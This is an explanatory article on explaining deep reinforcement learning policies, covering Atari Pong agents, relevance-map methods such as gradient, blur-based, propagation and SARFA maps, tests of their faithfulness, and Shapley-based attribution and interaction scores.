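# Explaining deep reinforcement learning policies: what relevance maps leave out, and what could replace them

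## What has to be explained when a trained agent picks an action?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The agent may play a video game, control a robot or time traffic lights. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, and the trained network often consists of a million or more unlabeled numerical weights. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to explain why a trained agent acts as it does. For agents that work from images, it usually produces a relevance map, a heatmap that scores each part of the image by its influence on the action. Such a map can mark a ball and a paddle as important without showing how the network uses their positions. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether any method can show this and how to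 check the result, and most of the experiments use small networks that play games.

### States, actions and values

Researchers describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. At each time step, the agent is in a state s and picks an action a. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, and the reward function gives the reward r, a single number. A policy is a function that maps the agent's observations to actions. It may fix one action for each state or give each action a probability.

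The agent's aim is a high return, meaning the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a point scored 50 steps from now adds about 0.6 to the return. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a), also called the Q-value, is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards.

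Explaining why a state has a high value is different from explaining why the agent chose a particular action in it. In a ball game, moving up and moving down may have almost the same Q-value while the ball is travelling away, because the agent has time to correct either mistake. When the ball is about to arrive, the two values can differ widely. An explanation of why the agent moved up has to account for that difference, which can't be done by explaining why the state value is high, for instance because the opponent is out of position.

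One common way to learn Q-values is Q-learning, which starts from poor estimates and corrects them after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and the reward received plus the highest estimated return from s′. The rule contains no information about balls or paddles, so the agent can learn to use any cue that helps predict the return, whether or not a human player would think of using it.

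### From four frames of Pong to one action

Pong, the simplest of the games that researchers use for this work, has three moving objects, a ball and two paddles. According to the manual for Atari's *Video Olympics* (1978), paddles move only vertically, a player scores a point when the opponent misses the ball, and the first to reach 21 wins. The Farama Foundation's *Pong* page describes the research version, in which the agent controls the right paddle and the computer controls the left one, which papers call the enemy. The agent gains a point when the ball passes the enemy and loses one when the ball passes its own paddle. The software offers six actions, but only moving up and moving down matter for play.

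Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that one network design could learn seven Atari games from the screen alone. They converted the console's colour picture, 210 pixels high and 160 wide, to grey, then shrank and cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels. A single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is going, so they stacked the last four frames, which makes 28,224 numbers per decision. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, gives the same reason for stacking frames.

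A convolutional network then processes the stack. Each convolutional layer has a set of filters, small grids of weights that slide across the image and give a high output where the image matches their pattern. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), prints code for a version with three such layers. The first slides 32 filters of 8 by 8 pixels in steps of four and produces a 20 by 20 grid of outputs per filter. The second and third layers have 64 filters each and reduce the grid to 9 by 9 and then 7 by 7. A fully connected layer of 512 units takes in all 3,136 resulting numbers, and a final layer turns its output into one Q-value per action. The agent takes the action with the largest Q-value, apart from occasional random moves that help it explore.

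The sizes of these layers limit where the network can compare two objects. Each output of the third layer depends on a patch of at most 36 by 36 pixels. If the ball and the paddle are farther apart than that, no convolutional output covers both, and the earliest layer that can combine them is the fully connected one. That layer holds about 95 percent of the network's 1.7 million weights. Each of its units mixes inputs from the whole screen, and no single weight can be read as "ball above paddle".

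Some networks output the probability of each action instead of Q-values. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a collection of trained agents, includes designs with an extra output for the state value. A relevance map for an agent with both outputs can explain either one, so readers need to know which.

### Three questions about one decision

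Suppose the ball is approaching the agent's paddle and the network picks "up". An observer can ask which objects mattered for that choice, which relation between them mattered, and what the policy would have done if that relation had been different.

The first of these requires a definition of an object. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) defines objects as small elements the agent can interact with, and describes each by its category, position, size and colour. Under this definition, the walls in Pong are part of the background. Which properties matter depends on the game. Colour is irrelevant in Pong (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024, *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*), but in Ms. Pac-Man it distinguishes the ghosts the player can eat from the dangerous ones.

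A relation is a property that involves two or more objects, such as the vertical distance from paddle to ball, whose sign shows whether the ball is above or below the paddle. Delfosse and colleagues compute relations as explicit functions of object properties. They also count speed as a relation, which compares an object's position with its own position a moment earlier.

Two policies can depend on the same objects but relate them differently. Let b be the height of the ball, p the height of the agent's paddle and v the ball's vertical speed, positive when it rises. One possible policy moves the paddle up whenever b − p is above zero, so the paddle follows the ball's present height. Another moves it up whenever b + 10v − p is above zero, so the paddle heads for where the ball will be ten steps later. With b = 50, p = 44 and v = 1, both policies move the paddle up, and a map that highlights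 the ball and the paddle is consistent with either.

An intervention can distinguish the two policies. This is a deliberate change to the game state, the input or the network's internal activity, made to see what else changes. If an experimenter reverses the ball's speed to v = −1 without changing its position, the first policy still moves up, while the second computes 50 − 10 − 44 = −4 and moves down. A good answer to the question about relations should predict this difference. A relevance map of the original frame does not predict it, because the map describes only that one state.

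When two cues normally agree, an agent may learn to rely on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but is not what the task is about. In Pong, for example, the program makes the enemy paddle follow the ball, so an agent could track the paddle instead of the ball. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe shortcut learning as "selecting the right actions for the wrong reasons". A high score cannot reveal a shortcut, because the actions are right as long as the game stays the same.

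### Convincing explanations and true ones

A relevance map that highlights the ball and both paddles looks sensible to anyone who has played Pong, but it may not show how the agent chose its action. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about language software, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. An explanation can have either property without the other. To illustrate the danger, they describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false explanation.

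Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. They are equally wary of tests that measure whether explanations help people perform a task. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

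Jacovi and Goldberg also identify an assumption behind heatmaps, that the parts of the input contribute independently of each other. For a Pong policy that follows the ball, this fails at the level of the chosen action. When the ball is at height 50, the policy chooses "up" if the paddle is at 44 and "down" if it is at 56, so the ball's effect depends on the paddle. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse the assumption, and they expect that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, since each one simplifies. They would rather have researchers measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and inputs. There is still no common measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, says that researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies, whose results can differ between tasks and models.

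An explanation can be post hoc, meaning that somebody makes it after the policy is trained, or the policy itself can be designed for people to read, such as a short list of rules. Relevance maps are usually post hoc. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a policy of the second kind is not automatically faithful, and that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same testing as any other. They cite attention, a mechanism inside some networks that weights parts of the input. Researchers first took it to be self-explanatory but later doubted that it was.

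### Why Atari, and at what price

Most of the evidence on these matters comes from the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets learning agents play Atari 2600 games. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) still call it the primary benchmark in reinforcement learning. They build tools for it, so they benefit from its standing, but Saulières also finds that most experiments with relevance maps used these games. Professional developers designed the games for human players, so researchers could not tailor them to favour a method, and they take little compute to run.

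Atari games are useful for research on explanations mainly because the experimenter can know the true state of the game. The console's working memory holds only 128 bytes, which encode everything that determines what happens next. The experimenter can read both this memory and the pixels on the screen, but the network playing the game receives only the pixels.

To find out what each byte of a game's memory represents, the OCAtari team let people and programs play, located the objects on screen by their colours, and looked for bytes that rose and fell with each object's position. They also altered bytes one at a time and watched how the picture changed. The resulting tool lists the objects in each frame directly from memory, about 50 times faster than the colour method. On seven games its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections, averaged 94 percent, against 77 and 31 percent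 for two neural networks that discover objects in images. The team scored detections against its own colour method, with a tolerance of five pixels, so the 94 percent measures agreement between two tools built by the same team.

Experimenters with access to a game's memory can also change its values, but they need to do so carefully. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) report in *HackAtari* that two memory cells in Pong hold the height of the enemy paddle. Overwriting cell 21 moves the paddle, but overwriting cell 50 has no effect, and the game replaces the new value at the next step. Some objects can't be changed this way, such as the ladders in Kangaroo, whose positions are not in memory. JAXtari gets around this limit by rewriting more than 45 games in code that anyone can edit. An agent can train on 100 million steps of play in under an hour on one graphics processor. However, the copies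 are not exact, and a policy trained on the original games does not transfer to them directly.

These conveniences limit what the results can show. Researchers usually train and test an agent in the identical game, and Blüml and colleagues object that this hides any reliance on shortcuts. Defining objects as small things leaves out the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, even though its layout determines which moves are possible. Outside such games, researchers can seldom read an object's true position from memory, and both the network and the list of actions may be far larger. Pong is a favourable test, so a method's failure there is more informative than its success, which may depend partly on having exact object positions.

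### The kinds of explanation on offer

Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers, none later than 2024, and sorted them by what they explain: 176 works explain a whole policy, 90 explain a single action and 13 explain a sequence of play. The largest group of works on whole policies, 88 in all, makes the policy itself readable, either by training it in a readable form or by fitting a surrogate, a simpler model that copies the original's actions. Others summarise behaviour through selected scenes or describe the game in terms that people understand, including objects and relations. For single actions, 31 works point to the expected outcome, such as the state or reward that the action should lead to, and 54 point to features of the present state, 32 of them using relevance maps. Only five works construct a counterfactual state, an altered state in which the agent would have acted differently,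 although this most directly shows what the policy would do if a relation changed. Of the 238 papers squarely within the field, only 55 compared their explanations with those of another method, and only 55 ran a study with users.

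## How are relevance maps made, and do they depend on what the agent learned?

To make a relevance map, a researcher chooses one output of the network, such as the Q-value of the selected action. Gradient methods compute how steeply that output rises or falls as each pixel changes, propagation methods trace the output back through the layers, and perturbation methods alter part of the image and run the network again. Researchers developed many of these methods for image classifiers, which label pictures. Different methods can produce different maps for the same decision, and some maps barely change when a researcher overwrites part of what the agent learned.

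### Gradient maps

A gradient map treats the network as a linear function for small changes around the current image. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, write this for a Q-value as

Q(s, a) ≈ wᵀs + b, where w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s

Here s is the list of pixel values, b is a constant, and w holds one slope per pixel, computed at the current image. If a pixel's slope is 0.3, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the Q-value by about 0.003. The method is fast because one backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, gives all the slopes at once.

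But the slopes describe only tiny changes. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues point out in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) that changing an image in the direction of its gradient tends to produce something unlike a real frame. When the ball in Pong moves, for example, several pixels change by a lot. Gradient maps can also be hard to read. In a Ms. Pac-Man example from Li, Sycara and Iyer's *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the agent goes right and the map highlights a vague region, without making clear which objects mattered. A variant called SmoothGrad produces cleaner pictures by averaging the slopes over many copies of the image with random noise added.

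### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus and colleagues wanted to remove information from part of a frame without adding any. A grey square covers up what was there, but it also adds edges and a colour. They note that such a square might even make a classifier more confident that a picture contains an elephant. They therefore blur the image around a chosen point. If I is the current frame, the altered frame is

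I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

where A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, M is a soft spot that is strongest at the chosen point and fades around it, and ⊙ multiplies images pixel by pixel. If the spot covers the ball, the ball's pixels spread out and the policy has less exact information about its position. The score of the point is

S = ½‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

in which π(I) lists the network's raw scores for all the actions, before it turns them into probabilities. The formula squares the change in each action's score, adds up the squares and halves the sum. These agents also output a state value, for which a second map uses ½(V(I) − V(I′))². Scoring every fifth pixel in both directions of an 80 by 80 frame takes 256 altered frames per map.

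To check the method, the team gave some agents a shortcut. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, with the pixels' brightness encoding an expert agent's most probable action, and trained new agents to copy the expert. Control agents saw random values in the same pixels. Both groups scored at or above human level, and the team could not tell them apart by watching them play, but the maps differed clearly in all three games tested. This is good evidence that the method can find a cue that indicates the action by itself and is separate from the rest of the image. The experiment does not test whether a map can show how an agent combines several cues.

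The map of an ordinary Pong agent was harder to interpret. As the ball approached, the map marked the agent's own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that exploited a predictable opponent. But these agents remember earlier frames, and the method blurs only the current one, so the agent may have been using the ball's path from memory.

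### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below that, until every pixel has a share. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the general rule as

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢⱼ / Σₖ qₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j in the upper layer, and the fraction qᵢⱼ measures how much unit i in the lower layer contributed to unit j. For each j, these fractions add up to 1, so total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

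The researcher has to choose q, and the simplest choice is the activity of unit i times the weight that connects it to unit j. For Atari games, Beylier and colleagues count only the positive contributions. For a simulated arm, whose inputs can be negative, they double the credit for positive contributions and subtract a share for negative ones. In the first layer, they distribute relevance in proportion to the squared weights alone, so even a black pixel can receive some.

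The method needs access to the network's weights, while perturbation methods need only its inputs and outputs. But it doesn't have to run the network on hundreds of altered frames, and Beylier and colleagues describe its maps as typically sharper than gradient maps.

### Hiding whole objects

Li and colleagues proposed scoring objects instead of pixels. Their program finds each object by sliding a small template picture across the screen. It then paints over one object with the background colour and compares the Q-values:

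w = Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)

where s′ is the same screen without the object. If w is positive, they call the object "good", since its presence raises the expected return. If w is negative, the object is "bad". Iyer and colleagues use the same formula. The resulting map is easier to read than a cloud of pixels, but somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as an object.

A small calculation shows how far these methods can disagree. Suppose one unit in a network subtracts the paddle's height from the ball's height. With the ball at 50 and the paddle at 44, its output is 6. The methods credit the two inputs as follows:

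| Method | Ball | Paddle |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Setting one input to zero and measuring the drop | 50 | −44 |
| Propagation, simplest rule | 50 | −44 |
| Propagation, positive contributions only | 6 | 0 |
| Propagation, positive doubled and negative subtracted | 12 | −6 |

All of these numbers follow correctly from their definitions. But the rule that counts only positive contributions gives the paddle no relevance, even though moving the paddle changes the output exactly as much as moving the ball. In a full network, other units may still give the paddle some relevance.

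### The worth of a state and the choice of an action

A map of a Q-value has a further problem, because the Q-value combines the value of the state with the advantage of the action, meaning how much better that action is than the alternatives:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a)

An object that changes only V(s) shifts the Q-values of all actions equally, without changing the agent's choice. Suppose a Pong agent rates "up" at 0.80 and "down" at 0.76. Masking the enemy paddle lowers these ratings to 0.50 and 0.46, while masking the agent's own paddle changes them to 0.75 and 0.78. Object masking scores the enemy paddle at 0.30 and the agent's paddle at 0.05, even though only masking the agent's paddle changes the action.

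In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) found the same fault in chess. In one position the chess program Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the trap, but removing it makes White's position much worse, so both the blur-based formulas and object masking mark it as important. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive, so a map that adds up score changes over all actions marks the pawn too, although the pawn has no bearing on the move Stockfish played.

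Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), tries to filter out both effects. It first turns the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

where the sum runs over all actions a′. Adding the same amount to every Q-value leaves these shares unchanged, so a piece that is equally useful for all moves drops out. For the chosen action â, the method computes the loss of share when a feature disappears:

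Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

Next it removes â from the list, recomputes the shares of the remaining actions and measures how much they differ between s and s′. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two sets of shares are identical. The last two steps are

K = 1 / (1 + D) and S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The second formula is a harmonic mean, which is low if either number is low. With Δp = 0.4, a feature that doesn't change the relative probabilities of the other actions (D = 0) scores 0.57, while one that changes them a lot (D = 4) scores 0.27.

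Puri and colleagues compared the maps with the pieces that three strong players had marked as important in 100 chess puzzles. SARFA's maps matched the players' choices better than the blur-based map and object masking did. This shows that its maps are plausible, but Stockfish may not choose moves the way a human expert does. SARFA's scores also depend on the scale of the Q-values. In the Pong example, masking the agent's paddle reverses the decision, but SARFA scores the paddle at only about 0.03 because the share of "up" falls only from 0.510 to 0.492.

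### Frames the agent has never seen

Blurring and masking can produce off-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the policy was trained on. In an ordinary game of Pong, for example, no frame has a single blurred patch, and the ball never vanishes from the newest frame while remaining visible in the three before it. If the network's output changes on such an input, the reason may be the missing information about the ball or the unfamiliarity of the image, and the score can't be used to tell which.

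There is some evidence that this happens. Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, replaced whole frames with black or random noise and found that their agents sometimes rated these frames higher than the real ones. Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, chose a different constant fill for each game because they found that agents were sensitive to blurring and to filling pixels with zeros. They also object that perturbation methods change each part of the image independently, so the result may not be physically meaningful.

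The severity of the problem depends on the game and the fill. Most Atari games have a dark background, so painting a ghost black in Ms. Pac-Man closely resembles a real situation in which the ghost is elsewhere. Removing a chess piece usually leaves a possible position but may make some moves illegal, so Puri and colleagues compare only moves that are legal both before and after the removal.

### Scrambling the weights

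Since a map can look convincing without being faithful, Huber and colleagues compared five perturbation methods by computation alone. They trained deep Q-networks on Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Space Invaders and Frostbite and used 1,000 states from each game. Two of the methods were the blur-based map and SARFA. The other three came from image classification:

- Occlusion slides a small single-colour square across the image and records how far the chosen action's Q-value falls.
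- RISE multiplies the image by many random masks and scores each pixel by the average Q-value when that pixel is visible.
- LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels, deletes random combinations of patches, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from the patches that remain. The model's weights become the map.

Huber and colleagues first ran the randomised-weights check, which Adebayo and colleagues had proposed for image classifiers in 2018. It replaces the learned weights of the output layer with random numbers, then does the same to the layer below, and so on down the network. After each step, a new map is made and compared with the original. If a map reflects what the agent learned, it should change a great deal. Huber and colleagues used three measures of similarity and first confirmed that pairs of random maps scored below 0.04 on all of them.

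Occlusion, RISE and SARFA passed. LIME passed on two measures but not on the third, which compares edges. Huber and colleagues think this is because all LIME maps of a state use the same patches and so have the same outlines, whatever the weights are.

The blur-based map depended only weakly on the output layer. To find out why, the team changed one part of the method at a time. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference. The map depended far more on the learned weights when the formula used only the chosen action instead of adding up changes over all actions.

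The arithmetic helps to explain this result. Blurring a patch changes the activity of the last hidden layer by some amount Δh, and the output layer multiplies that change by its weights W. The blur-based score is half the squared length of WΔh. If W is random, the score is on average proportional to the squared length of Δh, so the map still shows where blurring disturbs the hidden layer most, but it loses the information about which action the disturbance favours. Huber and colleagues applied the formula to Q-values. Greydanus and colleagues designed it for the action scores of a different kind of agent, for which the size of the effect could differ, but their original formula adds up all the actions in the same way.

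Huber and colleagues say that this check identifies methods that do not work at all but does not measure how well the others work. A method can depend on every weight in the network and still credit the wrong object, as the propagation rule in the subtraction example does.

### Uncovering the image pixel by pixel

In their second test, the insertion test, the researchers check whether the highest-scoring pixels drive the output. They start with a fully covered image and uncover 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 percent of the frame, beginning with those the map ranks highest. After each step they run the network and record its output for the chosen action. If the map ranks the right pixels highest, the output should rise quickly, which gives a large area under the curve.

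Huber and colleagues ran the test in four versions. They covered the image with either solid black or random noise, and they measured either the Q-value, as a proxy for the state's value, or the advantage, which they estimated as the Q-value minus the average Q-value over all actions. The table gives the mean areas for Ms. Pac-Man; higher is better. The last row gives the results for maps made of random numbers.

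| Method | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion with grey | 0.32 | −0.13 | 2.98 | 0.44 |
| SARFA with black | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blur | 0.62 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Blur-based map | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| LIME (best of three versions) | 2.83 | 0.94 | 0.67 | −0.36 |
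| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

No method did well in every column. Occlusion was best for the Q-value and SARFA for the advantage, as expected from their formulas. In the Ms. Pac-Man maps, for example, every method except SARFA often highlighted the score display, which shows how well the game is going but is useless for deciding where to turn.

The colour of the fill mattered just as much. Occlusion with black squares scored 3.08 when the test also used black and 0.54 when it used noise, and the pattern reversed with grey squares. The blur-based map stayed close to the random map in all four columns. In Frostbite it was also hardly better than random, scoring 0.58 against 0.51 when the test measured the Q-value with black. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps beat all the methods in the original comparison when the test measured the advantage with noise. Breakout was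 an exception to most of these patterns, and the LIME maps did best there on most versions of the test.

The scores behind these averages vary widely between states. Occlusion's mean is 3.08, with a standard deviation of 3.2. The team had also tuned each method's settings on the insertion test itself, using ten Ms. Pac-Man states. They excluded settings that took more than three seconds per map, which ruled out the best versions of occlusion and SARFA because those took 11 to 12 seconds.

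A good score on the insertion test therefore shows that the top-ranked pixels are enough to restore a particular output against a particular background. Most of the partly uncovered frames are off-distribution, so the score is weaker evidence about normal play. The test also doesn't show how the network combines its inputs, so it could not distinguish a Pong policy that follows the ball from one that anticipates its path. Huber and colleagues conclude that researchers should decide which question they want to answer before they choose a method.

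### Learned masks, and what researchers use now

VisionMask, the method of Zuo and colleagues, trains a second network to draw the map. This explainer receives a frame and outputs one mask per action, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The mask m for the chosen action then produces a partly hidden frame:

s′ = s ⊙ m + r ⊙ (1 − m)

where r is the constant fill. A second frame shows only what the first one hides. The original policy, whose weights stay fixed, processes both. Training rewards the explainer if the policy still picks its original action from the first frame and has no preference among actions on the second. Two further terms keep the masks small and smooth, since a mask that showed everything would reproduce every action and explain nothing.

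Zuo and colleagues tested VisionMask on Super Mario Bros. and three Atari games against LIME, RISE, SARFA and the blur-based map. In Super Mario Bros., the policy chose its original action on 91 percent of the frames masked by VisionMask, compared with 81 percent for RISE, 79 percent for LIME and 17 percent for both SARFA and the blur-based map. LIME's F1 score, averaged over actions, was only 0.23, compared with 0.70 for VisionMask, which suggests that LIME reached 79 percent mainly by preserving the most common action.

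The comparison favours VisionMask, because its training optimises almost exactly what this test measures. The blur-based map and SARFA probably did poorly because their maps, which were never designed as masks, darkened most of the picture. Zuo and colleagues suggest instead that these maps included nearly all the pixels, but such a mask would hardly change the frame, so the policy should repeat its action. The insertion test avoids this problem by using only the ranking of the pixels, and VisionMask led there too, with 0.63 in Ms. Pac-Man against 0.46 for RISE and 0.14 for the blur-based map. On the reverse test, which deletes the top-ranked pixels first, SARFA was slightly better in Ms. Pac-Man and Enduro once all the pixels were gone. When masks are learned, the explainer may also find shapes that push the policy towards the right action for reasons unrelated to the objects they reveal.

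Researchers still use the older methods. Beylier and colleagues rely mainly on layer-wise relevance propagation and repeat their main results with gradient maps, SmoothGrad and a perturbation method based on the work of Greydanus and colleagues. They add up the scores within each object and track the totals during training. They combine these totals with behavioural tests because they think the scores alone cannot establish that the policy uses a feature. They acknowledge that dividing a scene into labelled objects may obscure relational features such as distances and velocities.

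## Can scores for objects, or pairs of objects, show how they are combined?

An attribution is a number that credits part of an output to one input feature or object. Methods from game theory, the mathematics of how several players jointly produce a result, divide this credit more carefully than masking does. Researchers can also score pairs of objects, which can show whether the two reinforce or replace each other. But two policies that relate the same objects differently can still receive identical scores.

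### Dividing credit between two cues

Imagine two agents in a platform game. One opens a door only if it has a key and is standing at the door. The other jumps if there is a pit or an enemy ahead. For each agent, let f be 1 if it acts and 0 if it does not. Its two inputs are the agent's cues, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. The door agent follows an AND rule, so f is 1 only at (1,1). The jumping agent follows an OR rule, so f is 0 only at (0,0). Suppose both cues are present, so each agent acts. The baseline, the reference state for measuring contributions, has neither cue.

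Masking methods remove one cue at a time. Under the AND rule, removing either cue changes the output from 1 to 0, so each cue scores 1. Under the OR rule, the remaining cue keeps the output at 1, so each cue scores 0. Both cues look irrelevant, although the agent would not jump if both were missing.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this problem. It starts from the baseline, adds the features one by one, and records how much the output changes when each feature arrives. A feature's score is its average change over all possible orders. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the formula as

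φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

Here n is the number of features, v(C) is the output when only the features in the set C are present, and the sum runs over every set C that does not contain feature i. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the n features in which exactly the features in C come before i.

Two cues can arrive in only two orders. The first cue to arrive adds 0 and the second adds 1 under the AND rule, while the first adds 1 and the second adds 0 under the OR rule. Each cue therefore averages ½ under both rules. The redundant cues no longer look irrelevant, but the scores are the same for two agents that react in opposite ways when one cue disappears.

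This follows from the conditions that define Shapley values. They are the only scores that satisfy four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between the full output and the baseline output.
- Symmetry: two features with the same effect in every combination get the same score.
- Nullity: a feature that never has an effect gets zero.
- Linearity: if a function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

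For both AND and OR, efficiency requires the two scores to add up to 1 and symmetry requires them to be equal, so these two axioms alone determine that each score is ½. The axioms make the division fair in a precise sense, but they do not require different rules to get different scores.

A score for the pair does separate the two rules:

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

This pairwise difference measures how much the effect of one cue changes when the other is present. It is zero if the two effects simply add. Otherwise the cues interact, meaning that part of the output depends on them jointly.

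| Score | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one cue at a time | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Pairwise difference | +1 | −1 |

The positive value means that each cue needs the other, and the negative value means that either can stand in for the other.

### Pairs among many features

With more than two features, the pairwise difference depends on which other features are present. Beechey and colleagues describe a parliament of 100 members in which parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has two. Any two parties can pass a bill, so each party's Shapley value is ⅓, even though C is much smaller. If C is absent, A and B need each other to pass the bill, and their pairwise difference is +1. If C already supports the bill, either A or B is enough, and the difference is −1. A single score for the pair has to average these values somehow.

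In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020) average the pairwise difference over random orders of the features. For each order, they compute the difference with only those features present that come before both members of the pair. A single feature's score is its effect on its own, v({i}) − v(∅), and the single and pair scores add up to the total change in output. In the parliament, no party can pass a bill alone, so each party scores 0. Party C comes before both A and B in a third of the orders, so A and B score ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−1) = ⅓ as a pair, and the other two pairs get the same score.

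Dhamdhere and colleagues tried the index on several models, including a network that rates the sentiment of film reviews. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the interaction between the negation and the word it reverses made up 78 percent of the change in the network's score. For a network that answers questions about a text, pair scores showed which words in the passage the network matched with which words in the question. Earlier analyses of single words had not shown this. These are selected examples, but they show that pair scores can recover recognisable structure.

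Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, object that this index judges single features only by what they do alone. Their alternative looks for scores e that approximate the output for every set S of present features:

v(S) ≈ e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ

The sums run over the features and pairs in S. The fit minimises a weighted squared error and must be exact when all features are present and when none are.

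Tsai and colleagues illustrate the difference with 11 workers. A lone worker produces nothing. In a larger group, each worker adds 1 unit, but each pair subtracts 0.2 units because its members may not cooperate. The full group has 55 pairs, so it produces 11 − 0.2 × 55 = 0. Shapley-Taylor gives zero to every worker and every pair. Faith-Shap gives each worker 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the 1 and −0.2 used to define the payoff.

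In the parliament, Faith-Shap gives each party ⅓ and each pair zero, while Shapley-Taylor gives each party zero and each pair ⅓. Dhamdhere and colleagues conclude from their Shapley-Taylor scores that majority votes are "all about interaction", but someone with only the Faith-Shap scores might conclude that the parties act independently. Both calculations are correct, but a three-party vote contains a three-way interaction that scores for single parties and pairs can't represent, and the two indices distribute it differently among those scores. A pair score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which index produced it.

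With only two on/off features, the indices agree and lose no information, because the two single scores, the pair score and the baseline output determine all four values of f. But a ball or a flag can be in many positions, and a score that compares its current position with one baseline position leaves out all the others.

### Two rules with the same scores

Suppose an agent uses two numbers, the horizontal positions of the player and a flag, to decide whether to go right. Under rule A, it goes right if the player's position minus the flag's position exceeds 15. Under rule B, it goes right if the player's position exceeds 30 and the flag's position is below 25. Only rule A depends on the distance between the two objects.

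The method "removes" an object by moving it to its baseline position. Suppose the player is at 40 and its baseline position is 20, while the flag is at 20 and its baseline position is 30.

| Player, flag | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 20 (current state) | goes right | goes right |
| 40, 30 (flag at baseline) | does not | does not |
| 20, 20 (player at baseline) | does not | does not |
| 20, 30 (both at baseline) | does not | does not |
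| 60, 40 (both moved 20 to the right) | goes right | does not |

The scores depend only on the four rows above the last one, where the two rules agree. Both behave like AND in those rows, so removing one object at a time gives 1 and 1, the Shapley values are ½ and ½, and the pairwise difference is +1. Any other index computed from these four outputs would also be the same for both rules. The rules differ only in the last row, where both objects move 20 pixels to the right. The distance between them stays the same, so rule A still sends the agent right, but the flag is now too far right for rule B to do so.

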